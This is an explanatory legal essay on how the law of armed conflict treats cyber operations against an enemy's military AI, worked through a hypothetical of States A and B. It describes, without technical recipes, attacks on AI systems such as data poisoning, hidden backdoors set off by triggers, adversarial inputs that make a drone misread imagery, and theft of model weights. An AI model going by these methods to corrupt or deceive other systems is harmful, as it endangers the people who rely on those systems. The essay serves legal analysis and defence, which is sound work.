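# Cyber operations against enemy AI systems under the law of armed conflict

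## What can be sabotaged in an AI system, and which law governs it

Cyber operations against enemy AI systems are attempts by one state to steal, delete, corrupt, disable or deceive the artificial intelligence that another state relies on, usually through computers and networks. Armed forces now use AI to sort surveillance images, recommend targets and steer drones, and they are buying much more of it. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, reports in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) that the US government alone wants to spend over $50 billion on AI-enabled military capabilities in fiscal year 2027. Liivoja expects such systems to become a significant target in their own right.

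No treaty on the conduct of war mentions cyber operations against AI systems. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, still governs them, and it binds all sides once an armed conflict exists. States wrote most of it with physical destruction in mind, but an enemy can ruin an AI system without physically damaging anything.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI model begins with training data. For a model that recognises military vehicles, this would be a large collection of images, many of them labelled as, for example, a tank or an ambulance. During training, computers repeatedly pass these images through the model, compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly each time to reduce its errors. Training a large model can take weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips.

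The training run produces the model weights, which are the learned numbers, stored in ordinary files. The developer's program cannot recognise anything without them. Anyone who has the weights, the accompanying software and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

Training takes place in a data centre, a building full of servers with its own power supply and cooling, and finished models often run there too. The fielded system is whatever uses the model, such as a drone, a sensor or a screen in a command post. Some fielded systems carry a copy of the weights on board, while others send images over a link to the data centre and receive the model's output in return.

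Some of these parts are much easier for an enemy to reach than others. The weights of a military model are presumably well protected, but training data often is not. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, points out that governments and armed forces increasingly depend on data and models they do not fully control, including public datasets, text and images from the open web, and models shared by others. A saboteur may therefore be able to act without breaking into anything, by leaving corrupted material where a developer is likely to collect it.

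### What each kind of interference does

Computer security specialists usually classify harm to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, applies that scheme to military AI. It fits the five things an enemy might do to an AI system.

Copying breaches confidentiality but leaves the system running, so the deployer (the side that uses the system) may never notice. The breach can lead to other losses, since Saltini expects a hacker who knows more about a model to find further weaknesses in it, possibly including ways to fool its detection.

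The damage from deleting a model file depends almost entirely on whether another copy exists. A deployer with a good backup might lose a few hours, while one without a backup has to repeat the training run, but no equipment breaks in either case.

Corrupting a system damages its integrity, and an enemy can do it at several points. Tampering with a training run may waste the computation or produce a worse model. Data poisoning corrupts the training examples beforehand, so the model learns something false even though the run appears normal. Saltini warns that a poisoned military system could miss the right targets or mistake friendly forces for hostile ones. Poisoning can work with only small changes to the data. Hershkovitz cites a 2018 study on the blood thinner warfarin, in which a few targeted alterations to biomedical data misdirected a clinical model.

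Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a chosen trigger sets off. The model performs normally until a crisis or a particular signal activates the backdoor, perhaps long after the tampering. Defenders have difficulty finding backdoors beforehand. According to Hershkovitz, screening tools struggle with poisoned samples that look valid, while audits of the finished model are expensive and may still miss small distortions. The saboteur may also be unable to tell when the fault will surface or who will be using the model when it does, which matters for the legal analysis later.

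Disabling an AI system makes it unavailable. An enemy can do this by flooding its servers with traffic or locking their files with ransomware, and Saltini notes that neither method is specific to AI. Physical attacks can also disable a data centre, as the strikes in the Gulf showed.

An attacker can deceive a finished model with an adversarial input, which contains a pattern that makes the model misread it. This doesn't change the training data, the weights or the servers. Saltini gives the example of drone imagery altered to hide a mobile missile launcher. Poisoning and deception can lead to the same mistake on the battlefield, but poisoning changes the model and therefore every system that uses it, while a deceptive pattern affects only the systems that encounter it.

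Engineers call all of these "attacks". In the law of armed conflict, the word covers only acts of violence against the adversary, and states and scholars disagree about which cyber operations qualify.

### The law on going to war and the law on fighting it

International law has separate rules on whether a state may use force and how it must behave once fighting has begun. The United Nations Charter sets out the rules on resorting to force, often called *jus ad bellum*. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. The law of armed conflict, often called *jus in bello*, governs conduct during the fighting.

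The preamble to the 1977 Protocol, which now contains the main targeting rules, refers to both the law on when states may use force and the law on how they fight. In it, the states recall their duty under the Charter to refrain from force, then declare it necessary "nevertheless" to develop the rules that protect the victims of war. Wars happen although the Charter forbids them, and the people caught up in them need protection whoever is to blame, so both sides have the same duties in combat. A state fighting in lawful self-defence still commits a crime if it deliberately shells civilians, and an aggressor does not break the law on conduct merely by firing at an enemy tank. An "armed attack" under the Charter and an "attack" under the targeting rules are different things with different tests, though newcomers can easily confuse them.

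The law of armed conflict applies only if an armed conflict exists, which is a question of fact. Article 2 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 covers declared war and any other armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies being at war. PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)* notes that force by one side is enough. In the *Tadić* case, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between States". *International and non-international armed conflicts* infers a fairly low threshold from this, though the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop these rules, would exclude force used by mistake or by individuals exceeding their authority. Fighting between a state and an armed group has to be more intense and more organised before the law applies.

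Governments therefore cannot escape the rules by calling what they are doing something else. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* states that the law applies whether or not a war has been declared or recognised. The ICRC's *Hybrid threats, grey zones, competition and proxies* (2025) counts more than 120 armed conflicts in 2024, involving over 60 states, and stresses that the parties must comply whether or not they regard themselves as belligerents. It is much less clear whether a cyber operation could start an armed conflict by itself.

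### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Most of the law on targeting is based on three principles. *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out most fully.

Article 48 sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

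The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the civilian deaths, injuries or damage the attacker may expect are excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage it hopes to gain. The rule therefore allows some civilian harm from an attack on a lawful target, but limits it.

The rule on precautions in Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep incidental civilian harm low, and call the attack off if the harm would be excessive.

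The United States and Iran signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it, so none of the three is a party. They are still bound by customary law, which arises from the general practice of states that they follow because they believe the law requires it. It needs no signature. According to the ICRC, today's rules on the conduct of hostilities are found mainly in the Protocol and in parallel customary law, and both contain the three principles. Customary law may differ from the treaty in its details, so an argument from the exact wording of an article carries less weight against a state that never joined.

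### The Tallinn Manual

These principles are general, and governments have been slow to explain how they apply to computers. Jeff Biller, who teaches cyber law at the US Air Force Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that through 2025 states kept affirming that the law of armed conflict applies to wartime cyber operations but declined to work out how. Russia and China accept only that international law applies in general. Biller attributes the lack of detail partly to states' shared reluctance to adopt positions that could restrict a useful capability.

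Independent experts have tried to fill the gap with the *Tallinn Manual*, which restates, in numbered rules with commentary, how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, Estonia, sponsors it. The centre's member nations staff and fund its research and training, and it is outside NATO's command structure. The manual's first edition, published in 2013, covered the gravest operations, those that amount to a use of force or take place in war. Version 2.0, published in 2017, added everyday peacetime incidents. Nineteen international lawyers wrote it under the direction of Michael Schmitt, of the US Naval War College and the University of Exeter. According to CCDCOE's *Our mission & vision*, legal advisers from nearly 50 states also took part in the process.

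The *Tallinn Manual* is not binding. CCDCOE's page on the manual attributes its contents to the authors alone, not to NATO, the centre or any state. According to Defense Daily, former Estonian foreign minister Marina Kaljurand explained at the 2017 launch that "only states can offer formal and binding guidance" on how the law applies to cyber events. The manual is still the usual starting point for military lawyers, who can cite it as a careful argument about the law, but governments are free to disagree with it.

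A third edition of the Tallinn Manual has been in preparation since 2021, when CCDCOE invited experts everywhere to suggest revisions to reflect newer state practice. Schmitt, again the director, said in remarks published by the University of Reading that states were by then taking their own positions and that the manual had to keep up with them to stay useful. Just Security's page on Marko Milanovic lists him as co-general editor of the "ongoing" project, and in June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced that two of its lawyers had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of cyber disputes. CCDCOE still presents the 2017 edition as the most comprehensive analysis available, and there is no public sign of a release date for the third.

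Version 2.0, now nine years old, therefore remains the reference text. It is supplemented by a growing number of national positions, which are states' published statements of how they think international law applies in cyberspace. Liivoja regards treaty reform as unrealistic for now, which leaves national positions, military guidance and national legislation as the main way for the law to develop. National positions can help to interpret a treaty, and they are evidence of what states believe customary law requires.

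### The case of States A and B

We can test each rule on one hypothetical case. States A and B are at war. B's army uses a target-recognition model to identify military equipment in images from the field. The model runs in a commercial data centre that also hosts systems for hospitals and banks. B is training the model's successor in the same centre and keeps a backup of the current weights at another site.

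A is considering six operations:

| Operation | Part of the system | Likely result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Model weights | The model works as before, but A can study it or run it |
| Deleting the weights | Model weights | The model stops until B loads the spare copy |
| Spoiling the training run | Training run | The successor arrives late or performs badly; the current model is unaffected |
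| Poisoning the data | Training data | The successor learns errors or a backdoor, which may stay hidden for months |
| Disabling the servers | Data centre | The current model and the training run both stop, and hospital and bank systems may stop with them |
| Deceiving a drone | Fielded system | The drone misreads what is in front of it; the rest of the system works normally |

The war is already under way, so A does not need to ask whether any of these operations would start one, and the law on conduct applies to A whichever side began the fighting. The three principles bind both A and B as custom, so it matters little whether they have joined Additional Protocol I. The spare copy and the civilian tenants matter more, because the copy reduces what A gains by deleting the weights, and the presence of hospitals and banks raises the possible harm to civilians from shutting down the servers.

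## When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offense or defense. Most of the detailed rules that protect civilians from the fighting, including the proportionality rule and most of the precautions, apply only to attacks. Far fewer rules govern everything else an army does. In *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, Bobenrieth and Watts (2024) suggest that no step in the legal analysis of a wartime cyber operation may matter more than deciding whether it is an attack.

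According to CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, the violence that makes an act an attack can lie in either its means or its effects. A cyber operation can therefore qualify through its effects. Releasing poison gas, for example, is an attack because of what the gas does to people, even though it involves no blast or impact. The usual test is what harm one could reasonably expect, since the idea that the attacker must also want to cause harm has found little support.

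Rule 92 of the Tallinn Manual defines a cyber attack as an offensive or defensive operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The expected harm can be indirect. If a cyber operation cuts a hospital's electricity, the ICRC would count the foreseeable deaths of patients in intensive care. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States also take foreseeable indirect effects into account.

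The manual's experts all accepted Rule 92 but disagreed about whether it covers loss of functionality, where a system stops working although nothing is physically broken. Most sabotage of an AI system would have this result.

### Five views of the threshold

Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, arranges the possible answers on a spectrum. The narrowest is that no cyber operation is an attack, because sending commands to a computer is not in itself violent. Nobody seems to defend this position publicly, though Liivoja allows that some states that refuse to discuss the subject may hold it. It is hard to reconcile with a test based on effects. Under this view, the targeting rules would bind a pilot who kills patients by bombing a hospital's power line, but not a hacker who kills them by cutting off the power.

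The next view requires physical harm to people or objects. Israel has defended it in the most detail, in a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN database of national positions. It argues that "attack" has always implied physical damage, which is why states have never applied the targeting rules to economic sanctions, psychological warfare or some kinds of electronic warfare. On this view, cutting power to a military airfield may be an attack if the planner expects this to make an aircraft crash, but the power cut alone is not. Israel also treats physical damage as a technical fact that does not depend on how the victim chooses to deal with the failure, which would be useful to a commander who has to decide in advance whether an operation is an attack.

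Cyber operations rarely cause physical damage. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds that economic harm and loss of functionality are far more common. Ireland objects that defining attacks by physical harm alone might allow a belligerent to shut down a civilian electricity, banking or communications network without following the rules meant to protect civilians. In December 2023, a cyber operation against the Ukrainian mobile operator Kyivstar cut off about 24 million subscribers for two days and disabled bank terminals and air-raid alert relays. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the international law division of Ukraine's defence ministry, describes the operation in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026).

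On a slightly broader view, loss of functionality counts as damage if the owner has to replace physical components. Most of the Tallinn experts accepted this as a consequence of Rule 92. A permanently disabled circuit board is useless to its owner whether a hammer or malware ruined it. The test's weakness is that the result depends on how the equipment is built. If two operations each shut down a hospital for a week, and one hospital had to buy new circuit boards while the other could reinstall its software, only the first operation would be an attack.

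Ukraine's defence ministry adopts the replacement test in an internal Green Paper on cyber operations. Zavorotko presents the test as a compromise between the Tallinn majority's view and a broader reading, although by Liivoja's account it is roughly what the majority said. Zavorotko thinks the Kyivstar operation could plausibly be called an attack under this test, but the effects he lists are lost services and financial losses initially put at close to $100 million, and he doesn't mention replaced hardware. These effects would more easily meet a test that requires only that the system stopped working.

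A minority of the Tallinn experts held that disabling a system can count as an attack even without physical damage. The ICRC likewise argues that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whether the means are kinetic or digital. Supporters can also point to Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which lists neutralisation alongside destruction and capture in its definition of a military objective. If neutralising a target is one of the normal aims of an attack, it would be strange to exclude an operation that does so without breaking anything.

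The difficulty is deciding which losses of function count as an attack. Jamming stops a radio from working, yet armies have long jammed enemy radios without calling it an attack. France counts even a temporary shutdown as an attack if the enemy must act to restore the system, for instance by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. It does not count flooding a propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming. Costa Rica goes further and includes any disabling, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not", so locking a system's files with ransomware would be an attack.

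On the broadest view, corrupting or destroying data can be an attack even if every system keeps running, because a society can suffer badly from losing its medical or tax records while its computers work perfectly. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected this view because they did not consider intangible data an "object". The same question arises for model weights and training data. The view also needs a further test of importance or harm, because almost any intrusion alters some data, if only a log entry, and trivial tampering would otherwise count as an attack.

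### What states have said

Biggio and Kastelic found 36 published national positions at the end of 2025, of which 24 mention the notion of attack. They classify six of these as restrictive, meaning that an attack requires physical harm or its equivalent, and 12 as expansive, meaning that loss of functionality or another non-physical effect can be enough. The remaining six leave the question open.

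Israel and Denmark are the clearest members of the restrictive group. Denmark gives the example of an operation that targets a military air traffic control system and foreseeably causes deaths or substantial physical destruction. The other positions in the group are vaguer. Britain refers to effects the same as or similar to those of kinetic action, and Australia to the threshold of a kinetic attack. Bobenrieth and Watts note that some readers take Australia's wording to cover certain losses of functionality, but they do not think it settles the point.

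New Zealand is even harder to classify. It refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent and irreversible loss and put New Zealand in the restrictive group, whereas CCDCOE lists it among the states that accept that disabling a system without physical damage can be an attack. Moving one state would not change the overall picture, but the disagreement shows how much the count depends on the interpretation of a few words.

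States in the expansive group also differ from one another. France focuses on whether the target still provides its service. Germany's definition covers harmful effects on electronic systems and on the information they store, process or transmit, which places it close to the broad end of Liivoja's spectrum. Both exclude simple intelligence-gathering, and Germany and Costa Rica say expressly that breaking into a network and copying data is not an attack. So even under these comparatively broad definitions, A does not carry out an attack if it only copies B's model weights.

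Most states that have taken a side favor the expansive reading, but 12 states are a small basis for a rule of customary law, and most governments have not stated a position. NATO has not settled the issue either. Bobenrieth and Watts report that disagreement over the definition kept it out of a recent allied doctrine publication.

The United States has avoided a definition. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its military law manual, lists factors that suggest an operation is not an attack, including effects that are only reversible or temporary. Its examples are defacing a government webpage, a minor and brief disruption of internet services, briefly disabling communications, and spreading propaganda. The disruptions in these examples are all brief, which leaves open whether the United States would consider it an attack to disable a system for months. The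 manual's July 2023 revision did not clarify this. Bobenrieth's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), published by the Lieber Institute, points out that the revision left the cyber chapter as it had been since December 2016.

### What binds an operation below the threshold

An operation that is not an attack must still follow several rules. Some of them protect particular people and things regardless of the method used. Israel defines attack narrowly, but it accepts that the duty to respect and protect medical units covers all cyber operations. It also accepts a general requirement to consider the danger that any military operation poses to civilians.

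That requirement resembles the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) of the Protocol, which refers to "military operations", while the rest of the article mostly refers to attacks. The ICRC reads the duty as binding in its own right and as covering any manoeuvre or other activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. Britain applies it even to troop movements and expects commanders to reduce the effect on civilians as far as they can. Sceptics reply that the article is titled "Precautions in attack" and that its opening sentence is at most an aspiration. The American manual contains very little on constant care, and Bobenrieth and Watts want it to state whether US forces owe the duty under customary law.

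The United States relies more on military necessity. According to the US Department of Defense, a cyber operation that does not amount to an attack generally need not be directed at a military objective. However, forces must not direct it against enemy civilians or civilian objects unless militarily necessary, and they should not inconvenience civilians unnecessarily.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 set a stricter standard for enemy property, which an army may not destroy or seize unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The American manual applies this standard to cyber operations that are not attacks. Bobenrieth and Watts suggest that "imperatively" may mean that no other option would achieve a similar advantage. They explain that in the physical world, the rule on destruction usually concerns things an army already controls, such as a captured warehouse. An intruder who has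 locked the owner out of a server arguably has similar control over it. It is still unsettled whether that amounts to seizure, and whether a file is property at all.

The largest disagreement concerns Article 48, the basic rule on distinction, which requires the parties to direct their "operations", not just their "attacks", only against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic are inconsistent about whether distinction applies to operations below the attack threshold. In their general account of the law, they write that these operations remain subject to both distinction and constant care, and so may be directed only against military objectives. Later they discuss malware that deletes data in two data centres, one of them civilian, without causing physical damage. They conclude that on the restrictive view the rules on distinction would not limit this operation, leaving only constant care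 and possibly some special protections.

The wording of Article 48 favours their first answer. Yet armies lawfully direct many activities at civilians, including searches, requisitions, intelligence collection and propaganda, so Bobenrieth and Watts conclude that distinction cannot govern all wartime conduct. Biggio and Kastelic themselves make an exception for espionage and psychological operations. "Operations" in Article 48 therefore cannot mean everything an army does. It could still cover more than attacks if it means activities carried out with a view to combat, which is how the ICRC reads the similar phrase in Article 57. On that reading, deleting a civilian company's files to hinder the enemy's army would be lawful only if the target were a military objective, even if the deletion were not an attack. Under the American manual, the deletion would only have to be militarily necessary.

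### Deleted weights, a spoiled run and disabled servers

In the case of States A and B, most of the operations A is considering count as attacks under some views but not others. The answers in the table apply if A expects no deaths, injuries or further physical damage. The table omits the view that no cyber operation is an attack, under which every answer would be no.

| A's operation | Physical harm needed | Replaced parts count | Disabling is enough | Corrupting data is enough |
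|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the weights | No | No | Yes, if the model stops | Yes |
| Halting the training run | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spoiling the run quietly | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Shutting down the servers until B reinstalls software | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disabling the servers until B replaces parts | Only if the parts are physically damaged | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether the deletion is an attack can depend on B's spare copy of the weights. If B's staff have to fetch and load the copy, the deletion meets France's test because the model has stopped and B must act to restore it. If a second server takes over automatically, B loses a file but no service, and the deletion is clearly an attack only under the view based on data. The spare copy also makes the effect temporary, which under the American manual suggests that the deletion is not an attack. Without a copy, B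 would have to repeat weeks or months of training, and an American lawyer would find it much harder to call the loss brief. B would not have to replace any hardware in either case, so the copy does not change the result under Ukraine's test.

If A can foresee that patients will die when shutting down the servers takes the hospital systems offline, the shutdown is an attack even by the standard of states that require physical harm. If the hospitals can manage on paper for a day, Israel and Denmark would probably not call the shutdown an attack, while France would if B had to reinstall software to get the servers running again. The duty to protect medical units would bind A in either case.

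The hardest of the three cases is the one in which A secretly alters the training process so that the successor model is finished on time but recognises vehicles less reliably. The servers and the current model keep running, and the successor has not lost a function, because it never worked properly. Arguably, the operation meets France's definition because a training system that produces a bad model no longer provides the service B set it up for, but this stretches a test designed for equipment that has stopped working. Germany's definition fits better, since A has harmed information that B's systems were processing.

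The answer could also depend on what A expects B to do next. If A expects B's testers to reject the model, the likely result is delay. If A expects B's army to use the model and mistakenly fire on its own convoys, A expects deaths, and the sabotage could be an attack even under the physical-harm view. Israel would ask whether the link between the tampering and the deaths was close enough, given the months of testing and the human decisions in between. CCDCOE notes that there has been little discussion of how far reasonable foresight extends for this purpose. The same question arises when an enemy deceives a weapon directly.

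If the spoiled run is not an attack, A has no duty to assess proportionality, even though B may later use the faulty model near civilians. For states that accept constant care as a separate duty, it would then be the main protection for those civilians.

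## Whether model weights and training data are protected objects

The targeting rules protect civilians and civilian "objects", but Additional Protocol I does not define the term. A server is clearly an object. If a data file is too, deleting it is an attack even under a test based on damage, because the deletion destroys an object. Deliberately deleting a civilian file would then be unlawful, and civilian data lost when A attacks something else would count as incidental civilian harm. If a file is not an object, A could erase B's tax records without breaking the rules on attacks, as long as it did not expect to hurt anyone, damage anything physical or, in the view of some states, disable a system.

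### The argument that objects are tangible

The majority of the Tallinn experts did not regard data as an object. They relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible", and on the rule that treaty words have their ordinary meaning. A minority objected that armies could then delete valuable civilian datasets without restriction. The majority replied that this was an argument about what the law ought to be.

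Schmitt (2015), the manual's director, defended the majority's view against two scholars' criticisms in *The Notion of ‘Objects’ during Cyber Operations*, which appeared in the journal that had published them. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, he explained that tangibility had influenced the experts but had not settled the question by itself. Supporters of the majority also rely on what the drafters of the 1970s would have meant by "object" and deny that the meaning has changed since.

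Schmitt also compared deleting data without physical consequences to psychological operations, which the targeting rules do not cover. He thought calling all data an object would be too broad, because deleting one harmless civilian email would then be an unlawful attack. In his view, states would not accept a rule that prevented so much of what they already do.

### The argument that data is an object

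One of the two critics was Kubo Mačák, then a lecturer at the University of Exeter. His *Military Objectives 2.0* (2015) argues that the experts took "visible and tangible" out of context. The 1987 commentators wanted to distinguish a target from an aim such as victory, because a belligerent that could "attack" the enemy's aims could justify bombing almost anything. They were not deciding the status of data, and they mentioned computers only twice, once as a place to store treaty texts and once in connection with identity cards.

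Mačák then considers the meaning of "object". In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that states which use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration generally intend its meaning to evolve. The French and Spanish texts of the Protocol, which are as authoritative as the English, use *bien*, which is closer to "good" or "property". Quebec's civil code expressly includes intangible *biens*. Mačák accepts that one cannot simply import a definition from national law, so the comparison shows only that the treaty's wording leaves room for intangible things.

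His systematic argument draws on the rest of Article 52, which treats objects as things that an enemy can destroy, capture or neutralise. Data can be destroyed, and its destruction is a matter of fact even if the owner takes months to notice. In this respect data resembles a bridge more than public morale. This is a good answer to Schmitt's comparison with psychological operations, which work by changing what people believe.

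The third argument is about purpose. The Protocol exists to protect the victims of war, and Mačák thinks permitting the destruction of digital records would defeat that purpose when the law protects the same records on paper. One of his examples is weak. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share values briefly fell by $136 billion. The harm came from investors believing the report, so the incident looks much more like a psychological operation than the destruction of data. The alteration of hospital records is a better example, but it would already count as an attack under the narrow view if injury to patients was foreseeable. The argument matters most for tax or benefit records, whose loss could cause widespread hardship without injuring anyone directly.

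Mačák answers the point about the email by comparing it to a paper letter, which everyone accepts is an object. Armies do not mount operations to destroy one civilian letter. If letters burn when an army attacks a post office occupied by enemy troops, the proportionality rule applies to the loss, and it could apply to lost emails in the same way.

This works less well for propaganda. If A wipes a civilian news agency's website and posts its own message there, it has deliberately destroyed civilian data. CCDCOE suggests that long-standing state practice may have created an exception for psychological operations. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Data as a Military Objective* also accepts that data can be a target, but says that targetable data is difficult to separate from the data used in espionage and influence operations. The need for such an exception partly supports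 Schmitt's complaint that the definition is too broad.

### Essential civilian data and the views of states

The ICRC is more cautious. According to Biggio and Kastelic, it regards the status of civilian data as unresolved, but argues that failing to protect essential civilian data would leave an important gap in the law. Its examples of essential data include medical and biometric data, social security and tax records, bank accounts, companies' client files and election lists.

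A rule limited to essential data would not cover a harmless email, but someone would have to decide which data is essential. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), an account of a November 2025 workshop, calls this test impractical and points out that data may stop being essential and lose its protection. An attacker looking at an unfamiliar server would often find it hard to tell whether the data on it is essential.

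Biggio and Kastelic count only 11 states whose national positions address whether data is an object. Israel and Denmark say that it is not, seven states say that it is, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica, and two want further study. An older list from CCDCOE adds Chile to the opponents and Finland, Norway and Romania to the supporters.

Israel and Denmark, the two opponents of treating data as an object, still leave data some protection. In its statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel accepts that the targeting rules apply if deleting or altering data is expected to cause physical damage and the operation otherwise qualifies as an attack. Israel and Denmark also define attack narrowly, while the five named supporters take the broad view of both questions. The states that have taken a position clearly favour treating data as an object, by seven to two, but most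 states have not taken one.

### Applying the debate to weights

Model weights, like a document, record information. If B printed the weights on paper, anyone who burned the paper would destroy an object. Supporters of the tangible view can reply that the paper is the object, and that its digital equivalent is the disk, which survives the deletion and can be used again.

Weights are more like a machine part than a document, because people run them instead of reading them. B's recognition software is useless without its weights, like a vehicle without its engine. If deleting the weights stops the system, a lawyer can treat the computer system as the damaged object and ask whether loss of functionality is enough to count as an attack. The legal status of data therefore matters most for files not in use, such as archived weights, a partly trained successor or a collection of training images.

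Comparing weights to a weapon is less helpful. The comparison may explain why A would be entitled to target the weights, since weapons contribute to military action, but it does not show that weights are objects. Israel could reply that the drone is the weapon and the weights are only information inside it.

Some experts would treat weights and training data differently. Participants in the Lieber Institute workshop discussed a distinction between "process data", which includes AI models, and "content data", which includes training data. According to Mačák, Heather Harrison Dinniss makes a similar division and limits her argument that data can be an object to code and other operational data. If only operational data is an object, deleting B's weights could be an attack, but deleting the images B needs to retrain them would not be. Mačák would count both kinds of data as objects, partly because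 content such as weapons logs and timetables for moving supplies can matter as much to an army as code does.

Because B has a spare copy, whether A destroys an object by deleting one file depends on whether the object is the file or the model itself, meaning that particular set of numbers. If it is the file, the deletion destroys an object even though an identical file survives, just as burning one of two copies of a map destroys a map. If it is the model, A destroys nothing until the last copy is gone. The first reading seems better, because it fits the way the law treats paper copies and does not depend on backups that A may not know about. Even so, because B has a spare, A might gain too little from the deletion for the file to qualify as a military objective.

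### A company's weights, an army's weights and shared training data

Suppose the data centre also holds a civilian company's model for counting vehicles in traffic camera images. If data is an object, A may delete the army's weights if they are a military objective, but not the company's while they remain civilian. CCDCOE discusses a comparable military dataset, which records the location and readiness of warships and aircraft. That dataset would probably be a lawful target, since losing it would impede the enemy's operations and force the enemy to spend resources restoring it.

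If data is not an object, neither set of weights has protection of its own under the attack rules. A could often delete the army's weights on either view, so the debate matters mainly for the company's. The ICRC's concern with essential data would not clearly help the company, because a model that counts cars is much less important to civilians than their medical records. The case for protecting a hospital's diagnostic model would be stronger, and the separate duty to protect medical units might also cover it.

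Training data is harder to classify because armies and civilians may use the same collection. If A alters a public set of vehicle images that B's army uses, it also tampers with data that civilian researchers rely on. Mačák thinks that altering data, like deleting it, would most likely count as harm. A could instead publish new, misleading images and wait for B to collect them. A would not have altered any existing file, so it would be difficult to identify the object it had damaged, even if the resulting model was just as faulty. The Lieber Institute workshop report warns that errors from a poisoned large language model can spread if the model writes code for other systems. A legal test that covers only changes to existing files would miss much of this harm.

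### Copying the weights

Copying leaves B's weights intact. Even Mačák, who wants the targeting rules to cover data, accepts that misappropriating it might not be the kind of harm those rules cover. Copying is also not "capture" in the ordinary sense, since capturing a tank deprives the enemy of it.

In wartime, this kind of theft is normally espionage. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations permits measures to obtain information about the enemy. Bobenrieth and Watts note that the American manual lists network intrusions and the theft of private information as examples of operations below the attack threshold. The manual also allows a state to use cyber operations to learn about foreign technology. Armies may also collect intelligence from civilian sources, so A could copy the traffic company's weights as well as the army's.

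A's later use of a stolen copy of B's model does not turn the theft into an attack. If A runs the copy to locate B's tanks, the resulting strikes are subject to the same rules as any others. If A studies the weights to find a pattern that will fool B's drones, it must separately assess whether that deception is lawful.

If A copies B's weights and then deletes the originals, the deletion may be an attack even though the theft was not. Planting a backdoor may not be an attack under the American manual, which includes implanting malicious code for later use among its examples of operations that may fall short of one. A state that treats data as an object could reply that A has already damaged the weights by altering them. A may also corrupt files by accident while breaking in. CCDCOE explains that if data is an object and A can foresee this loss, A must consider it under the rules on proportionality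 and precautions, even though it intended only to gather intelligence.

### The older rule on enemy property

Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations forbids an army to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Because the article refers to "property", while the attack rules in Additional Protocol I refer to "objects", it might protect weights where those rules do not.

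In the Lieber Institute's *Understanding the Distinction Between Property Destruction Governed by Hague Article 23(g)* (2024), former US Army lawyer Jeffrey Lovitky explains how the two sets of rules fit together. The Hague rule once governed almost all destruction during hostilities, and the Protocol replaced it only for attacks. Lovitky therefore applies the attack rules to property the enemy controls and the Hague rule to property the destroying side controls. This means the Hague rule can permit destruction that the attack rules would forbid. For example, an army may not attack a civilian house that is not a military objective, but once it has captured the house, it may demolish it if military necessity requires. Lovitky considers this fair because the army can first move the civilians away.

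Deleting a file remotely does not fit this division well. B still controls the server, which suggests that the attack rules apply, but in Israel's and Denmark's view the deletion may not be an attack. If control alone decided which rules apply, neither set would protect the weights. Lovitky's account of the history suggests a better answer. If the Protocol replaced the Hague rule only for attacks, the Hague rule should still cover destruction that is not an attack, whoever controls the property. The American manual supports this reading because it applies the Hague rule to operations below the attack threshold.

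The weights would also have to be property. In discussing occupied territory, most of the Tallinn experts said that data is not property in the strict sense, though Mačák points out that they cited no authority for this and that a minority disagreed. Bobenrieth and Watts readily treat servers and wires as property, but find it much harder to define property in the software and data that this hardware carries. A state that refuses to call data an object because it is intangible may well refuse to call it property for the same reason, though it would not have to, since national laws already recognise intangible property such as patents.

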